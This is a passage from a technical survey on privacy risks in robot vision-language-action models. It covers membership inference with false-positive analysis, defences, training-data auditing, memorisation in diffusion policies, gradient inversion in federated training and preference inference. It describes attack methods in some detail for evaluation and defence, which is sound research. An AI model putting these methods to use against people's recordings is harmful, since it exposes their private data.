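General vision-language models, which often see each example only once, leak much less. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on four families of these models, using member and non-member images from the same source. No attack reached an AUC of 0.60 on the COCO collection of photographs. One of the seven, from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), prompts a model to describe an image several times and checks how well the descriptions agree. Its AUC was between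 0.46 and 0.58 on six datasets from a later stage of training.

Zhu and colleagues also identified three conditions that make the attack feasible:

- The developer fine-tunes for several passes. After ten passes over a small dataset, the AUC rose to between 0.61 and 0.65.
- The attacker has the exact text that the model learned to produce. With it, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79 after only three passes.
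- The attacker combines the scores of many images and asks about the whole set.

Three conditions help the attack on fine-tuned policies: the policy makes many passes over its training data, the attacker has the recorded actions, and each demonstration consists of multiple steps. Actions also have few acceptable alternatives. Descriptions of the same kitchen can vary widely, but most sensible movements towards a given pill box are similar, so the attacker has less irrelevant variation to deal with.

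About 200 demonstrations is a realistic amount for fine-tuning, roughly the upper limit that Google DeepMind gives for moving On-Device 2 to a new robot. The results are therefore directly relevant to a factory or hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own recordings, although LIBERO is a simulation. Real footage varies more in lighting and background, which could make each recording easier to recognise or add noise to the scores.

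We can infer little about pretraining from these results. A model that passes once or twice over 100,000 hours of video is trained on each recording far fewer times than OpenVLA was here. Repeated recordings may be an exception. Zhu and colleagues could separate training data from other data somewhat better in one model whose training datasets shared many images, and they suspect that the duplication was the cause. A robot demonstration that appears in several merged collections could be easier to detect for the same reason.

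The way a policy represents its actions also affects how well a score detects training demonstrations. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of bins in OpenVLA's action tokens from 64 to 512, the AUC of the likelihood score fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but the AUC of action error stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. In the pill-box example, where actions run from −40 to 40 mm, the same change would narrow each bin from 1.25 mm to 0.16 mm. With narrow bins, a model can divide its probability among neighbouring tokens that produce nearly the same movement, so the likelihood of the recorded token falls but the movement hardly changes. A developer who measured only likelihood would wrongly conclude that finer bins had improved privacy.

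### What a bystander cannot do

Peng and colleagues write that "externally observable action behaviors can leak information about the training data", but their experiments don't show that watching the robot is enough to run the attack. In every test, they fed the recorded images into the policy and read the exact numbers it returned. A visitor to a ward sees the robot respond to the current scene rather than the recorded images, and can't read its commands.

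A visitor could try to recreate the recorded scene in front of the robot, but would have to match the camera's position, the light and every object on the table. A rough reconstruction would probably not be enough, because strong changes to the images weaken the attack, as the tests of defences below show. The attack also depends on the instruction. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with "What action should the robot take?", the AUC of the confidence score on OpenVLA fell to 0.50.

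The attack therefore requires black-box access and a copy of the recording, including the images from the robot's own cameras. A patient who filmed the session on a phone does not have those images. The people who have them are mainly the operator's employer, the company that ordered the collection, its contractors and anyone who has stolen the files. Such an attacker learns that the developer used the recording, but nothing new about what happened in the room.

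Someone who has both can carry out the attack quickly. Testing a demonstration of 125 steps takes 125 queries, or about half a minute with OpenVLA at the speed Shi and colleagues measured. A provider would have trouble spotting the queries because they show a robot at work, as ordinary queries do. A customer whose robot runs the model offline could feed it the recorded images in place of the camera's.

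Someone with white-box access, who has stolen a fine-tuned model or downloaded one that its owner published, can also look in the model's internal values for signs that a demonstration was used in training.

More access to a model does not guarantee a better attack, because the model may have retained little about a recording for any attacker to find. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal values of their vision-language models, and in most cases the AUC stayed below 0.65.

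### Shortcuts in membership tests

Many published membership results are unreliable because the members and non-members came from different sources. Zhu and colleagues examined a popular test for vision-language models in which the members were photographs collected before 2014 and the non-members were from after 2024. They trained a small image classifier to tell the two groups apart without access to any vision-language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99, far above those of most real attacks.

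They then built a test in which none of the images had been used in training, but the two groups still came from different sources. Several attacks still separated the groups, one with an AUC of 0.90, because they had been detecting the age or origin of the images.

The study of VLAs largely avoids this flaw, since its members and non-members came from the same LIBERO suites. The AUC of 0.50 before fine-tuning is also reassuring, because the action-error score could not separate the two halves of LIBERO-Spatial until the model had trained on one of them. But a model that cannot yet do the tasks makes large errors on both halves, which could hide a small difference between them. A stricter check would be to fine-tune a second model on the other half and see whether the scores reverse.

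In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often mislabel non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that an attack can identify the group of similar samples a model has memorised, but not the exact sample within it. The LIBERO experiments partly test this, because each suite has only ten tasks and the training half included about 20 demonstrations of each. The attacks still separated the training demonstrations from other demonstrations of the same task. They might fail to distinguish two consecutive attempts by one operator with the objects in the same place.

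### From a score to an accusation

An attack that detects most members can still be wrong about most of the candidates it flags. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) criticise earlier studies for not reporting how often their attacks mislabelled non-members. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, and an attack finds 70% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 70 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged candidate has about a 41% chance (70/169) of being a member.

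In general, the probability is

*mT* / (*mT* + (1 − *m*)*F*),

where *m* is the share of candidates that are members, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. If half the candidates are members, the same attack is right about 99% of the time when it flags one.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. The next table shows why, using action error on single steps and assuming that 1% of candidates are members.

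| Policy | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Flagged steps that are members | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Flagged steps that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.92 | 70% | 41% | 58% | 85% |
| π0-FAST | 0.97 | 73% | 42% | 29% | 74% |
| π0.5 | 0.93 | 33% | 25% | 6% | 38% |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have almost the same AUC, but at the stricter threshold the attack finds nearly ten times as many members on OpenVLA.

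For whole demonstrations, the uncertainty comes from testing on only 100 non-members, which is too few to rule out a true false positive rate of 3%. At that rate, an attack that found every member would flag 100 members and 297 non-members among the 10,000 candidates, so only about a quarter of the demonstrations it flagged would be members.

An investigator can also limit the share of wrong accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that can be added to an existing attack to keep the expected share of non-members among the flagged samples below a chosen level. In the example with 41% certainty, that share is 59%. Lowering it to 5% would require flagging fewer recordings.

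Stronger attacks are probably possible. Peng and colleagues apply one threshold to every step, although some steps, such as closing the gripper, are hard to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' attack compares how likely the observed result would be if the sample was in the training data with how likely it would be if it was not. At low false positive rates, it was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks. To make that comparison for a VLA, an attacker would need to fine-tune more policies, some with the recording and some without it. Each fine-tuning of OpenVLA took Peng and colleagues 17 to 28 hours on four graphics processors, so ten runs would take one to two weeks.

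### Blurring the actions

Peng and colleagues tested five defences against the action-error attack on OpenVLA, using LIBERO-Spatial. All five change the model's behaviour at query time and leave its training unchanged.

| Defence | What it changes | AUC of the attack | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | about 0.92 | about 70% |
| Random dropout | Switches off a random share of internal values | 0.72 | 67.2% |
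| Random decoding | Draws each token at random instead of taking the most probable | 0.85 | 72% to 74% |
| Action noise | Adds random numbers to each movement | lower | falls sharply |
| Action rounding | Rounds each movement to a coarse grid | lower | falls sharply |
| Image changes | Crops the image, changes its brightness and adds noise | lower when strong | can collapse when strong |

The figures for dropout and decoding describe their better settings. More aggressive dropout lowered task success further.

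Noise and rounding work poorly as defences because the attack and the robot depend on the same precision. The mildest rounding that Peng and colleagues tried allows only multiples of 0.5. At the scale of the pill-box example, this turns a forward movement of 12 mm into one of 20 mm, which may be enough to knock the box over. The coarsest allows only multiples of 2, so almost every movement becomes zero.

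With random decoding, a milder defence, the provider can flatten the token probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescaling them. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same movement, so occasionally choosing the second most likely one barely affects the robot's performance, but it also does little to hide a close match with the recorded action.

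Dropout gave the best trade-off of the five, but it probably would not protect a whole demonstration. The AUC of 0.72 appears to be for single steps. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and a demonstration supplies only as much evidence as ten independent steps, averaging the scores across its steps would raise the AUC to about 0.97. An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, since dropout changes them at random. Someone with white-box access can turn dropout off.

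Protection during training may work better because it limits what the model retains. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models with differential privacy reduced a membership attack to close to random guessing, but the models also improved less.

Any defence that hides from a competitor whether a demonstration was used in training also hides it from a worker or company with a legitimate complaint. A developer who has trained on stolen demonstrations therefore has an incentive to turn on dropout and describe it as a privacy feature.

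### Auditing unauthorised use

A manufacturer might upload demonstrations so that a provider can fine-tune a private policy, under a contract that forbids any other use. If the provider releases a new general model a year later that is suspiciously good at the manufacturer's job, the manufacturer can run the attack described above, because it has the recordings and, as a customer, black-box access to the new model.

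A high score would be a reason to investigate but not proof. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an accuser must show how often the test would accuse an innocent developer (its false positive rate). This would require training the same model without the disputed recordings and seeing how it scores. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat the training. A false positive rate measured on OpenVLA and LIBERO does not apply to someone else's model.

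Comparing the disputed recordings with newer ones doesn't solve this. The newer ones may show different parts, lighting or operators, which would recreate the flaw that Zhu and colleagues found. The provider could also say it recorded the same job at another factory, and near-duplicates do cause false alarms.

Earlier work audited policies by training other models for comparison. *TrajDeleter* (2024) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded steps and their rewards. Unlike in the VLA experiments, the training error was nearly the same for recordings the policy had trained on and for others. The paper's auditing method instead trains several policies on the disputed recordings and checks whether they and the suspect policy assign similar values to the recorded actions. An auditor could do something similar with a VLA fine-tuned from a known open model,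 but not with a general model of unknown origin.

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that rests on a random choice the data's owner made beforehand. The owner prepares *N* equally plausible versions of a recording, releases one at random and keeps the others secret. Later, the owner ranks all the versions by their score on the suspect model. If the model never trained on the released version and nothing else in its training data depended on the choice, that version is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. If the owner treats a rank in the top ten of 1,000 as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the model and however the developer trained it.

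A robotics company could do this with existing methods. Before it hands over demonstrations, it can record twice as many as it needs, release a random half and keep the rest secret. If the provider never trained on the released half, every possible half of the recordings is equally likely to receive the highest scores. With 20 recordings there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, so the chance that all ten released recordings outscore all ten withheld ones is 1 in 184,756. A less perfect ordering would still be evidence, and the company can calculate how likely it would be to arise by chance. Using many recordings also helps when each gives only a weak signal. Zhu and colleagues found that combining images improved detection markedly even when the AUC for one image was barely above 0.5, so the method might work on pretraining data too.

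The method fails if the released recordings influence other training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that never saw the *Harry Potter* books but learned about them from many web pages. Similarly, if a laboratory publishes a demonstration of a clever way to fold shirts and others copy it, a policy trained only on the copies may still favour the original. The risk is much lower for recordings that the company gives privately to one provider.

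A positive result also does not show how the developer used the recordings. *Leaky Students* covers a form of distillation in which the student model never receives the reference answers as training input, yet an attacker could still detect which examples were involved. A provider might likewise train one policy on a customer's demonstrations and use it to teach another. The second policy could then test positive, although the provider could truthfully say it had never trained that policy on the recordings.

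## Recovering the contents of demonstrations

Attackers can use membership inference only to check whether a recording they already have was used in training. Someone who wants to see a stranger's kitchen, or to learn how a rival's robot seats a cable, has to extract the contents of demonstrations from the finished model or the training process. Researchers have shown that small policies can replay recorded motions, and have recovered images from the training updates of small networks. Nobody appears to have recovered camera footage from a VLA.

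### Storing, repeating and recovering

A model has memorised a demonstration if its weights hold something close to that record, as well as the general skill. It regurgitates the demonstration if it outputs the record or a near copy. In reconstruction, an attacker recovers a record they did not have. Wang and Luan similarly distinguish extraction, in which a model is made to emit its training data verbatim, from inversion, in which sensitive content is worked out from the model.

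Memorisation need not lead to regurgitation. A VLA might memorise the label on a pill bottle because the label helps it recognise one training scene, but it outputs only movements, so it can never show the label. Regurgitation need not lead to reconstruction. A robot might replay one operator's exact motion every day, but a person watching could not tell it from a new motion generated by the policy. An attacker who triggers the replay by submitting the recorded images already has the recording. Reconstruction is also possible without regurgitation, because an attacker who sees the training updates may be able to work out images that the finished model would never output.

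### Policies that replay their demonstrations

Diffusion policies generate actions by removing noise in steps, much as flow matching does. Developers typically train them on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the networks often have more than 100 million weights. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a policy in effect finds the training image most like the current one and replays the actions recorded with it.

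There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that ordinary demonstrations pair each observation with a single action, because a camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice. Flow matching, in which the network learns the direction *a* − *z* from the mixture *x* = *s a* + (1 − *s*) *z* of action and noise, shows the consequence most simply. If only one action goes with an observation, that direction is always

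(*a* − *x*)/(1 − *s*),

which leads straight to *a*. Suppose the recorded movement is 12 mm and the network receives *x* = 4 mm at *s* = 0.5. The direction is 8/0.5 = 16, and following it for the remaining half of the path adds 8 mm, which gives 12 mm. Any other starting noise leads to 12 mm too. A network that fits its training data perfectly therefore replays the recorded action whenever it sees a training observation.

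He and colleagues tested what happens with a new observation, which the formula doesn't determine. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were spread evenly over the workspace, except for one square left empty. The policy used a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They then put the cup between the training positions, moved it across the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, added objects such as a hammer, and replaced the fixed camera's picture with photographs of a cat and a dog.

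They scored each generated motion as

*S* = 1 − *d*/*D*,

where *d* is its average distance from the closest training motion and *D* is the distance between the closest and second-closest training motions. If those two are 40 mm apart, a motion halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that stays 2 mm from the closest scores 0.95. Scores stayed near 1 for familiar scenes and for scenes with added objects. With the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the nearest recorded motions and did not blend them. With strange images, it fell back on one or two recorded motions.

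The cat and dog photographs are weaker evidence than they seem. They replaced only the fixed camera's image, and the cup stayed in a training position, so the wrist camera may still have guided the arm.

Chew Chia and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an artificial task in which observations and actions were lists of 16 numbers. Fifteen of the numbers in each action were random, so a policy could match all fifteen only by having memorised the training action. Policies trained on 1,000 examples often matched them when given their training observations, but policies trained on 100,000 almost never did. Chew Chia and colleagues judge that typical datasets are in or near the range of sizes at which diffusion policies memorise.

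Neither experiment used a VLA. A fine-tuning set of 200 demonstrations is about the size that diffusion policies memorise, but a VLA also learns many other motions in pretraining and might blend them. Peng and colleagues found high membership scores, which show that fine-tuned VLAs fit their training actions unusually closely, but not that the models replay those actions in new scenes.

### A lookup table in place of the network

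If a diffusion policy only looks up recorded motions, a real lookup table should work just as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). They trained a small image network to turn each recorded moment into a short list of numbers, and stored each list with a pointer to its place in the demonstrations. When the robot runs, ALT converts the current images with the same network, finds the most similar stored list and replays the actions that followed that recorded moment. If no stored list is similar enough, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar.

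| Policy | Cup grasps completed | Right recording chosen in seven altered scenes | Time per decision | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the nearest raw image | 63.3% | 6 | 0.09 s | not given |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5 | 2.65 s | 5.3 GB |
| ALT | 100% | 5, with the other 2 flagged as unfamiliar | 0.009 s | 45.5 MB |

ALT matched the diffusion policy's success rate at less than 1% of its size. But the success rates appear to have been measured at the 30 cup positions used in the demonstrations, where the table always has a suitable motion stored. They show that replaying stored motions is enough for this task, but this doesn't establish how the diffusion policy works. The similarity scores are better evidence that it also replays motions from the demonstrations.

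A developer can't easily avoid this memorisation by training for less time. He et al. set aside a third of their demonstrations and tracked the policy's error on them. The error was lowest at about step 650, but the policy then still reproduced even its training actions poorly.

ALT would be a poor choice for a company that wants to keep its recorded motions secret, because anyone who stole it could read them all directly. Someone who stole a diffusion policy would first have to get the network to produce the motions.

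### What a replayed motion gives away

In the cup experiment, each motion shows where the gripper closed, and therefore where the cup stood. An attacker who collected all 30 motions could map the cup's positions. The gripper's opening would show roughly how wide the cup was, and the timing would show how fast the operator worked. For a manufacturer, the order in which a robot picks up parts and the angle at which it inserts them may be the whole secret. In a home, a replayed motion might reveal the height of a drawer and how often the operator missed the handle.

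To collect the motions, an attacker would need realistic pictures with the object in many places, because nonsense images seem to trigger only one or two motions. They would also have to tell copied demonstrations from new motions. One possible clue is output that barely changes with the random starting noise. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes how an image generator that has memorised a picture can return nearly the same picture for its caption whatever the noise. This clue is less reliable for robots. In Chew Chia and colleagues' test, a policy trained with one action per observation kept giving a single action even for observations far from its training data, where that action was less often a recorded one.

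Recovering the camera footage from the motion is much harder. With seven numbers per action and 256 possible values for each, a demonstration of 125 steps contains 875 bytes of actions, while a single uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes. The same movement could have been recorded in many different kitchens, and behaviour cloning does not train the network to make its actions depend on details such as the wallpaper. An attacker with the weights could search for an image that makes the policy produce a given motion, but that image might look nothing like the original. In the cup experiment, a photograph of a cat also led to a recorded motion.

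### Models that generate future scenes

How much an attacker could see of the scenes that a world-action model predicts depends on its design. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes four:

- The model generates future frames, and a second network works out the actions that would produce them.
- The model generates frames and actions together.
- The action network reads the video model's internal values, which avoids the cost of generating full frames.
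- The model predicts the future only as an extra exercise during training.

The last two don't have to produce frames while the robot works. Even with the first two, a provider can withhold the frames, because the robot needs only the actions. An attacker who has the weights can run the video part directly if the weights include it.

No published test appears to have measured whether a world-action model or a robot video model reproduces its training frames. The closest evidence comes from tests of generalisation. *DreamGen* (2025) fine-tuned a video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking up and placing objects in one laboratory. Given only a first frame and an instruction, the model generated realistic videos of new behaviours and new surroundings. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gave a video model unfamiliar action sequences and concluded from example videos that it was not "merely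 memorizing training sequences". Both models can do more than copy, but a model that usually generates new video can still reproduce a few of its training recordings.

*ST-WAM* (2026) describes a failure it calls "Training-Distribution Hallucination", which affects video-generating world-action models when the scene looks different from their training data. If the name means that scenery from training appears in the predicted video, an attacker could try to cause the failure on purpose. The paper treats it as a robustness problem, not a privacy problem.

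Tests of general video generators give mixed results. *VMDT* (2025) compared the output of text-to-video models with their training clips and found no sign of verbatim copying. The average similarity was about 0.24, against about 0.7 for text-to-image models, where 1 means identical. But a low average can hide a few copied clips, and even one could expose someone. *VidLeaks* (2026) found that comparing videos frame by frame misses weak traces of memorisation because most frames are redundant, but that comparing generated frames with a few key frames reveals which videos the models trained on. Motion can also leak separately from appearance, and a copied motion could matter more to a factory than a copied background. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) measures memorisation of motion and appearance separately.

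A convincing test on robots would use scenes where the first frame doesn't show the private information. Suppose a demonstration shows a robot opening a bathroom drawer, and the attacker has a picture of the closed drawer. If the model's predicted video of the next few seconds shows the actual medicine boxes inside, the attacker has learned something new. Repeating the test on a second model trained without that demonstration would show whether the boxes could be predicted without it. Praxis-1's public weights and fine-tuning code may be enough to run this test, provided that the code can output the predicted frames.

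### Training without pooling the recordings

In federated learning, several companies or households train one model without handing over their recordings. A central server sends every participant, called a client, the current weights. Each client trains on its own data and returns either its new weights or a gradient, which lists how its data would change each weight. The server combines these updates and starts another round.

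*FedVLA* (Miao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first federated method for training VLAs. It divides the model into a "stem" that processes the inputs, a shared "trunk" and a "head" that produces the actions. Clients send only the trunk's weights to the server and keep the stem and head. The trunk contains several small networks called experts, and each client also reports how often it used each one. The server gives more weight to clients whose use of the experts resembles that of the others.

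In the experiments, each client had one task. The four real tasks, which included opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles, had about 50 demonstrations each. The table shows the average success rates.

| Training method | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All data on one server | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Federated, with plain averaging | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| FedVLA | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Federated training therefore reduced performance very little. Miao and colleagues say that it preserves privacy because the recordings never leave the client, but they report no attempt to reconstruct a recording from the updates. Later work has not settled whether this is possible. *ForgeVLA* (2026), which trains on robot logs that have no written instructions, leaves stronger privacy guarantees to future work. *Co-VLA* (2026), which extends federated training to other VLA designs, still calls the area underexplored.

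The server can learn something about the clients' work from the expert counts alone. Suppose three clients use three experts in the proportions 80-10-10, 75-15-10 and 10-10-80. FedVLA's similarity measure gives 0.997 for the first two clients and 0.26 for the first and third. The server can infer that the first two robots probably do similar work, which a manufacturer may not want known.

### Working back from an update

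Gradient inversion recovers training data from the update a client sends. The attacker, usually someone who runs the server or has broken into it, knows the client's starting weights. They make up some data, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the data until the two updates match.

A tiny model shows how gradients can reveal training inputs. Suppose the model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. The gradient for each weight is the model's error times that weight's input, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself. If the client trains on the inputs 3 and 4 and the error is 0.5, it sends the gradients 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives the exact inputs, 3 and 4.

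Averaging gradients over several examples makes recovery harder. If the client also trains on the inputs 1 and 2, again with an error of 0.5, the averaged gradient is 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The same division now gives 2 and 3, which matches neither example. The number of examples averaged in one training step, called the batch size, is therefore one of the most important conditions in these attacks.

Large networks have no such simple formula, so the attacker has to search. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined searches by a server that follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn about the training data from the updates. It concluded that, for image classification and object detection, reconstructing images "appears improbable" in modern, performance-optimised systems, even with one image per batch. The two attacks below succeed partly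 because the attacker has extra help.

### Recovering an agent's experience

He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that learn from rewards. Each training record contains a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s*′. The client shares gradients of a network *Q* that estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given state. For one record, the gradient is

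(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*) ∇*Q*(*s*, *a*), with *y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ discounts future rewards and the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′.

The reward and next state affect the gradient only through the target *y*, so different records can produce the same gradient. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state with value 10 gives *y* = 10, and so does a reward of 10 followed by a state with value 0. In the game Seaquest, an earlier attack produced a plausible image of the scene but left out the divers.

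He and Anle narrowed the search by requiring the recovered record to obey the environment's dynamics. They first trained a network *f* to predict the next state from a state and an action. Their attack minimises the mismatch between the two gradients plus three penalties: one for states far from the known average, one for impossible rewards, and ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖², which grows when the action could not have led to the next state. They assumed the attacker already had 0.3% of the training data.

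The attack worked well on single records. In Pong, the mean squared error of the recovered state was 0.000008 for one record and 0.044 for ten, and batches of more than three often produced only noise. The state of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a short list of numbers and was easier to recover. Its error was only 0.0003 with ten records, and the search took 91 seconds.

Adding random noise to the gradient stopped the attack but also ruined the training. The table shows the results for Hopper.

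| Variance of the noise | Actions recovered | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 81% | 95.5 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 73.5 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 20.3 |

He and Anle also report that neither rounding the gradients nor homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers it cannot read, fully prevented the attack. The encryption result is surprising, since an attacker who sees only encrypted gradients should have no readable gradients to match.

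Most VLAs are trained by behaviour cloning, which uses neither rewards nor *Q*, so this ambiguity would not arise for them. The dynamics penalty could still help an attacker put recovered frames in order or reject impossible ones. A public video model that predicts the next frame from an action might serve as *f* for a robot.

### Recovering images from low-rank updates

A client fine-tuning a large model may send only its low-rank (LoRA) updates, which give an attacker less information. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the images, using ViT-Small, a vision transformer with about 21 million weights.

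A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and uses numbers called positional embeddings to record where each patch belongs. Clients normally leave these numbers fixed during low-rank fine-tuning, so the update contains little information about position. Earlier attacks often recovered patches correctly but misplaced them in the image.

In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server distributes a modified network with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The client's update then includes gradients that help put the image patches in order. The attack also uses an image generator trained on similar public pictures, so it searches only among realistic images.

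The paper calls this server "honest-but-curious" because it doesn't interfere with training. That label is generous, since the server chooses a design that leaks more. But clients would have little reason to object to the design, because the modified network was slightly more accurate (85.0% against 84.4% on a collection of car photographs).

The next table shows the results for photographs of faces at 64 by 64 pixels. PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels. A typical error of 10% of the brightness range gives 20 dB, and an error of 1% gives 40 dB. SSIM compares structure, and identical images score 1.

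| Images per batch | PSNR, earlier attack | PSNR, new attack | SSIM, earlier attack | SSIM, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

With one image per batch, Badiya and colleagues could recover recognisable individuals. With 32, the new attack was barely better than the old one.

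Clients usually take several training steps before they send anything, which also protects their data. When each client had 16 small photographs and took two to eight steps, the reconstructions had an SSIM of only 0.22 to 0.24.

### How far this is from training a VLA

FedVLA's clients train with batches of 256 time steps and go through their data five times per round. A client with 50 real demonstrations of about 50 time steps each has about 2,500 time steps, or about ten batches, so it takes about 50 training steps before it reports to the server. Both the batch size and the number of training steps are far larger than the image attack could handle.

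Other differences favour the client. The server never receives the updated stem, so it cannot calculate exactly how an image would affect the trunk. A VLA such as OpenVLA has more than 300 times as many weights as ViT-Small, and the attack has to run the network for every adjustment. Badiya and colleagues used 10,000 adjustments for faces. They also tried SigLIP, which relates images to text and whose image encoder OpenVLA uses. With four small photographs per batch, the new attack again gave clearer pictures than the old one. However, they assumed that the server knew the accompanying text, and they did not test robot actions.

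Robot recordings may nevertheless be easier to attack than their batch size suggests. A batch of 256 moments from one robot with a fixed camera may show the same kitchen throughout, whereas 256 unrelated photographs would mix 256 scenes. The moving arm would probably blur, but the room might stay recognizable, as in a long-exposure photograph. FedVLA also runs for 1,000 rounds, so the server receives many updates from the same recordings and could combine them. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on a VLA. Research on recovering video from shared gradients is recent even outside robotics, and *Images in Motion?* (2025) describes itself as a first look.

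### Hiding the update

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients have the updates 5 and 7 and the secret number is 100, they send 105 and −93, from which the server can recover only the total, 12.

How well secure aggregation protects a client depends on the size of the group. When four clients each trained on one small photograph, the new attack reached an SSIM of 0.59 despite secure aggregation. This is close to the 0.63 it reached against one client with a batch of four, because in both cases the server receives the contributions of four images mixed together. In a federation of four factories, secure aggregation would add only modest protection to what large batches already provide. With FedVLA, the server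 would also still need each client's expert counts.

Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, hardly affected the attack on ViT-Small. SSIM was 0.77 with clipping and 0.79 without it. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered SSIM to 0.31, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03, but the noise also made the trained model less accurate.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, try to reduce the loss of accuracy by adding noise only at right angles to the gradient. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, adding the perpendicular noise (−4, 3) gives (−1, 7). Both numbers change, but the update still moves the model 5 units in the useful direction. Ordinary noise would sometimes push the model backwards. On photographs and chest X-rays, Ren and Zhang report a better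 balance between privacy and accuracy than earlier defences achieved. They have not tried the method on a robot policy, where a small loss of precision can make the gripper miss.

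## Inferring a user's preferences or identity from a personalised policy

If Anna has taught her robot to put her heart tablets in the top drawer, anyone who can run the robot can find out where she keeps them without recovering any footage of her kitchen. They can hand it a packet and see where the robot puts it.

This is attribute inference, which means deducing a fact about a person, such as a preference, from a model's behaviour or internal values. Unlike membership inference, it doesn't require a copy of a training recording. Even if the developer deleted every demonstration Anna gave, the robot would still go to the top drawer, because she trained it to. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, accordingly treats privacy as a problem of interaction as well as data storage.

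*Position* (2025) uses the term "inferential privacy risk" for the risk that robots draw sensitive conclusions from data that are not themselves sensitive. People watching a robot can draw such conclusions too. For example, a visitor who sees the robot fetch tablets at eight every morning and evening may suspect a chronic illness.

### From a few examples to a written rule

A user can state a preference with very few examples. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) described a household robot whose user typed in a handful of placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and black and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarised these as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applied it to new objects. In 96 written scenarios, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other place, the model chose the right place for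 91.2% of new objects. The real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

TidyBot's rule is plain text that the user, or anyone else who opens the file, can check. A policy fine-tuned on demonstrations contains no such text, but a visitor who sees a robot put away four garments has the same kind of evidence that the language model had, and could ask a language model to infer the rule. The 91.2% therefore roughly indicates how well a stranger could predict where things are in a home after watching a robot tidy it.

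### Locking a preference behind a key

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) considers a general policy that has been fine-tuned to one user and that another person later gets to run. Giving each user a separate policy would not protect their preferences, because anyone who obtained a user's policy would also obtain that user's preferences. The paper's method, PRoP, uses one network for all users and changes its behaviour when a user supplies a key, such as a password converted into bits.

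A small extra network, the key encoder, turns the key into a list of multipliers δ between −1 and 1. A layer of the policy normally computes *f*(*Wz* + *b*), where *z* is the list of features coming into the layer, *W* and *b* are trained weights and *f* is a fixed function. With a key, it computes

*f*(*W* diag(δ) *z* + *b*),

which means that each feature is first multiplied by its own number from δ.

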